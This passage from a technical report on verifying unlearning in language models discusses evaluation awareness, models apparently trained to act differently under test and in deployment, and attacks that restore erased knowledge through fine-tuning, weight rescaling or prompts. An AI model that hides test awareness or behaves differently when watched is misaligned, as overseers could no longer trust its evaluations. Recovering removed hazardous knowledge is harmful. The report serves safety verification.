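The edit also made the model refuse less often, even on questions where it mentioned no test with or without the edit. On those questions, its refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when Feng and colleagues fixed random neurons instead. They estimate that the loss of statements about tests explains only 4% to 10% of the overall drop in refusals, and that about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the model had been using its awareness of the test to decide whether to refuse.

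To check for unstated awareness of being tested, a verifier first needs to know when it is present. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The newer version mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, but when asked afterwards it identified tests in 45.5%, up from 12.5%. Counting only spontaneous mentions would have suggested that awareness had fallen. However, asking afterwards doesn't establish what the model had recognised at the time, because the question itself may have prompted the recognition.

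Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt. Against these labels they scored ten linear probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens and a set of activation oracles, which are copies of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. They built all of these from the model as it was before this training. Across four benchmarks, the median AUROC was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.717 for the best lens and 0.632 for the best oracle. These figures overstate how well the methods work, because they come from the best position and version. On one benchmark, none of the three was distinguishable from chance.

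If probes score near chance while awareness is present, the same score after an erasure is almost no evidence that awareness is gone. The result shows that ready-made detectors do not transfer reliably, but the information may still be easy to read, since probes trained directly on the section sign might do better.

The label also has a problem, because the sign evidently tracks whether a question looks like an exam better than it tracks suspicion of a safety test, and safety evaluators care more about the latter. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, which look like an exam, but on only 5.0% of requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Before training, the model had shown suspicion of a tester's intentions on 14% of the HarmBench requests.

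Suppose a developer suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, sees it refuse 90% of harmful requests, and concludes that it will refuse about the same share in ordinary use. The developer edited the model only for the test, so the conclusion assumes that the edited model under test behaves like the unedited model in deployment. Hua and colleagues knew what deployed behaviour should look like because they had trained their model to behave differently in tests and in deployment. For an ordinary model, nobody knows the deployed behaviour in advance, and an edit like that of Feng and colleagues would lower refusals for reasons unrelated to awareness. A partial check is to apply the same edit while the model responds to messages from ordinary use. If the model does not register those messages as a test, the edit should change its behaviour very little, and a large change would mean that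 the edit affects something else.

### Hazardous knowledge behind an interface

When a company serves a model through an interface, outsiders can send it text but cannot read or change its weights. The most important claim is then that no attacker's prompt will produce outputs containing the erased knowledge.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, show how much a test result can depend on the form of the question. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about places, and it refused all 159 test questions, such as one asking for Canada's capital. They then had a much smaller model suggest answers and asked the trained model whether each one was correct. When the suggestions included the right answer, the trained model gave it the strongest "yes" in 90.8% of cases, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model.

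The knowledge was clearly still readable, but an attacker would have gained nothing from it. Over all 159 facts, the trained model's choice was right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. A safety argument should therefore compare what an attacker can get from the model with what they can get elsewhere. Capitals are obviously easy to find elsewhere, but a step in making a weapon may not be.

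Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect unlearning cannot prevent this, because a capable model can learn the material from its prompt and then behave as if it had never been removed. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still had this ability. If the model has a search tool, it may find the material without the user supplying it. *UnUnlearning* concludes that providers will need content filters as well as unlearning.

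The provider must also test the version it serves. Companies often compress models by storing each weight in fewer bits, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when compression leaves four bits per weight. A passed test on the full-precision model therefore doesn't show that the concept is gone from the compressed one.

When a provider hosts the model, passing well-designed tests supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a user who supplies none of the hazardous information is unlikely to get it from the model. This can still be a valuable part of a safety case, because the provider can also add filters, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

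### Hazardous knowledge in downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes the weights, it can do none of those things. Attackers can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and run it however they like, so the claim that modest further training does not bring the knowledge back becomes central. Proud and Fram write the requirement as

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A(B),\;f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathcal M_f\big(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))\big)\le\tau.$$

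Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $a$ for any attack within the budget $B$, and $f$ for any question format in a stated set. The function $\mathrm{cast}$ rounds the weights to the precision at which people will run them, $\mathcal M_f$ is the model's score on the erased subject, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable score. A second condition limits the damage to other abilities.

None of the methods that Proud and Fram tested met these conditions. The researchers used harmless substitutes for dangerous skills, such as programming in Perl. Their cleanest edits changed a single layer and removed about half of the model's ability in Perl without damaging its Python or Bash. In all five repeats, fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of what the edit had removed. The models had at most eight billion weights, and programming in Perl is very different from making a biological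 weapon. Still, if a method can't keep a model from relearning Perl, there is little reason to be confident that it would work for more dangerous skills.

Their work also shows how a recovery test can give a false pass. Fine-tuning usually stores weights with 32 bits, but people often publish and run models with 16. Rounding to 16 bits cancels any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. It removed an estimated 82% of the Perl ability recovered by the gentlest attack (95% interval 51% to slightly over 100%). At learning rates at least ten times higher, almost all the measured recovery survived. A verifier who tried only the gentlest attack would have missed most of the danger.

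A more basic problem, raised by Rosati and colleagues, is that the number of fine-tuning steps needed to recover an erased concept depends partly on how the model's weights are scaled. An attention layer multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the product, and therefore every output, unchanged. But it changes the steps gradient descent takes, which can make recovery much faster. In one run with a small BERT model, rescaling cut recovery of an erased task from 280 steps to 25.

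Rosati and colleagues then applied this rescaling to the models of O'Brien and colleagues, the strongest example so far of resistance to fine-tuning. After 293 updates on biosecurity questions, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once they account for scaling.

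The comparison does not fully support that claim, because they sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered model they compared it with. The filtered model still did worse on held-out questions, with 54.0% against 60.0%, although three runs of each are too few to be sure of the difference. The experiment does show that the number of steps alone is not a safe measure of resistance. A verifier should let the attacker choose the scaling and the optimiser as well as the learning rate.

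O'Brien and colleagues note that the remaining risk depends on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control. Any safety claim about downloadable weights therefore holds only up to some level of attacker resources. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today", and the recovery experiments on unlearned models support this conclusion.

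### How far one pass should move a verifier

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the strength of a test affects what a pass is worth. Before testing, a verifier gives equal odds to two possibilities: the eraser has removed the concept, or it has only hidden it. An erased model would pass the test 95% of the time. A model that hides the concept would pass 40% of the time, because the test doesn't look everywhere. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of erasure after a pass is

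$$\frac{0.95\times0.5}{0.95\times0.5+0.40\times0.5}\approx0.70.$$

A second test with the same pass rates can add a lot or nothing:

| Evidence | Probability that the concept is gone |
|---|---|
| No test | 50% |
| One pass | 70% |
| Two passes, fully correlated tests | 70% |
| Two passes, partly correlated tests | 76% |
| Two passes, independent tests | 85% |
| One failure | 8% |

Two tests are independent in this sense if, when we already know whether the concept is erased or hidden, the result of one does not help predict the result of the other. They are fully correlated if they always give the same result. Retraining the same linear probe with a new random seed gives a nearly fully correlated test, whereas a relearning test may detect hidden concepts that a probe misses. In the partly correlated row, a model in which the concept is hidden passes the second test 70% of the time if it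 has passed the first.

A verifier's confidence after a pass depends as much on the starting odds as on the tests. If the verifier starts out 20% confident that the concept is gone, one pass raises that to only 37%. Even a 50% starting point may be too high for unlearning, since Song and colleagues found that most of the 398 unlearned models they examined still gave internal access to the forgotten names. A pass is also weaker evidence if the builder trained the model against the test. If that training raised the pass rate of hidden concepts from 40% to 90%, a pass would raise the verifier's confidence from 50% to only 51%.

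A failed test usually changes the probability that a concept is gone more than a passed test does, because finding the concept once shows that it is still there, while a pass leaves open the possibility that it remains somewhere the test didn't search. If a model gives a supposedly erased fact that nobody could have guessed, clean results on other tests can't outweigh that. In the example, a failure is twelve times as likely if the concept is hidden as if it is erased, while a pass is only 2.4 times as likely if the concept is erased as if it is hidden.

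This depends on erased models rarely failing. Suppose a strict probe often mistakes a correlated feature for the concept, so that erased models pass only 60% of the time, while models that still contain the concept pass 5% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that the concept is gone from 50% to 92%, but a failure would lower it only to 30%. Reference models and balanced data are worth the effort because they keep false alarms rare, which makes a failure stronger evidence that the concept remains.

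The 85% figure applies only to whether the concept is gone, not to whether the system is safe. A safety argument must also show that the labels are right, that the harm depends on the concept, and that the concept can't easily be brought back.

### Wording a claim

A claim in a safety case should be no broader than the test behind it. *MANCE* aptly describes information as "no longer recoverable by this probe" when the probe performs at chance. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly describes its method as slowing recovery without preventing it, and advises against treating unlearned models as equivalent to models that never saw the data.

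A usable claim names the concept and how the testers labelled it, the data, the predictors or attacks, the budget, and the access the testers had. It should also give the result as a limit and list the nearest things it does not cover. For erased vectors that a company plans to share, it could read as follows, with invented figures:

> No tested predictor identified the gender given by the subject's pronouns with more than 52% accuracy (95% upper limit) on 10,000 held-out English biographies, half of them about women. The verifier trained linear classifiers, neural networks, kernel machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and boosted trees on 20,000 other biographies, with 20 settings and three restarts for each type. The verifier had the erased vectors and the eraser's formula. This result does not cover other languages, larger training sets, or recipients who already know the subject's occupation.

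For a model with downloadable weights, the claim has to describe attacks as well as predictors:

> After every tested attack, the released model's accuracy on 2,000 four-option questions about the erased subject was at most 33% (95% upper limit). A reference model trained without the subject reached 30% after the same attacks. The attacks used up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens, with full fine-tuning and LoRA, five learning rates, two optimisers and four scalings of the weights. The verifier tested three question formats in 16-bit and 4-bit precision, with access to the released weights, the original model and a list of the developer's own tests. This result does not cover attacks with more updates or tokens, information supplied through prompts or tools, or practical skills that the questions do not measure.
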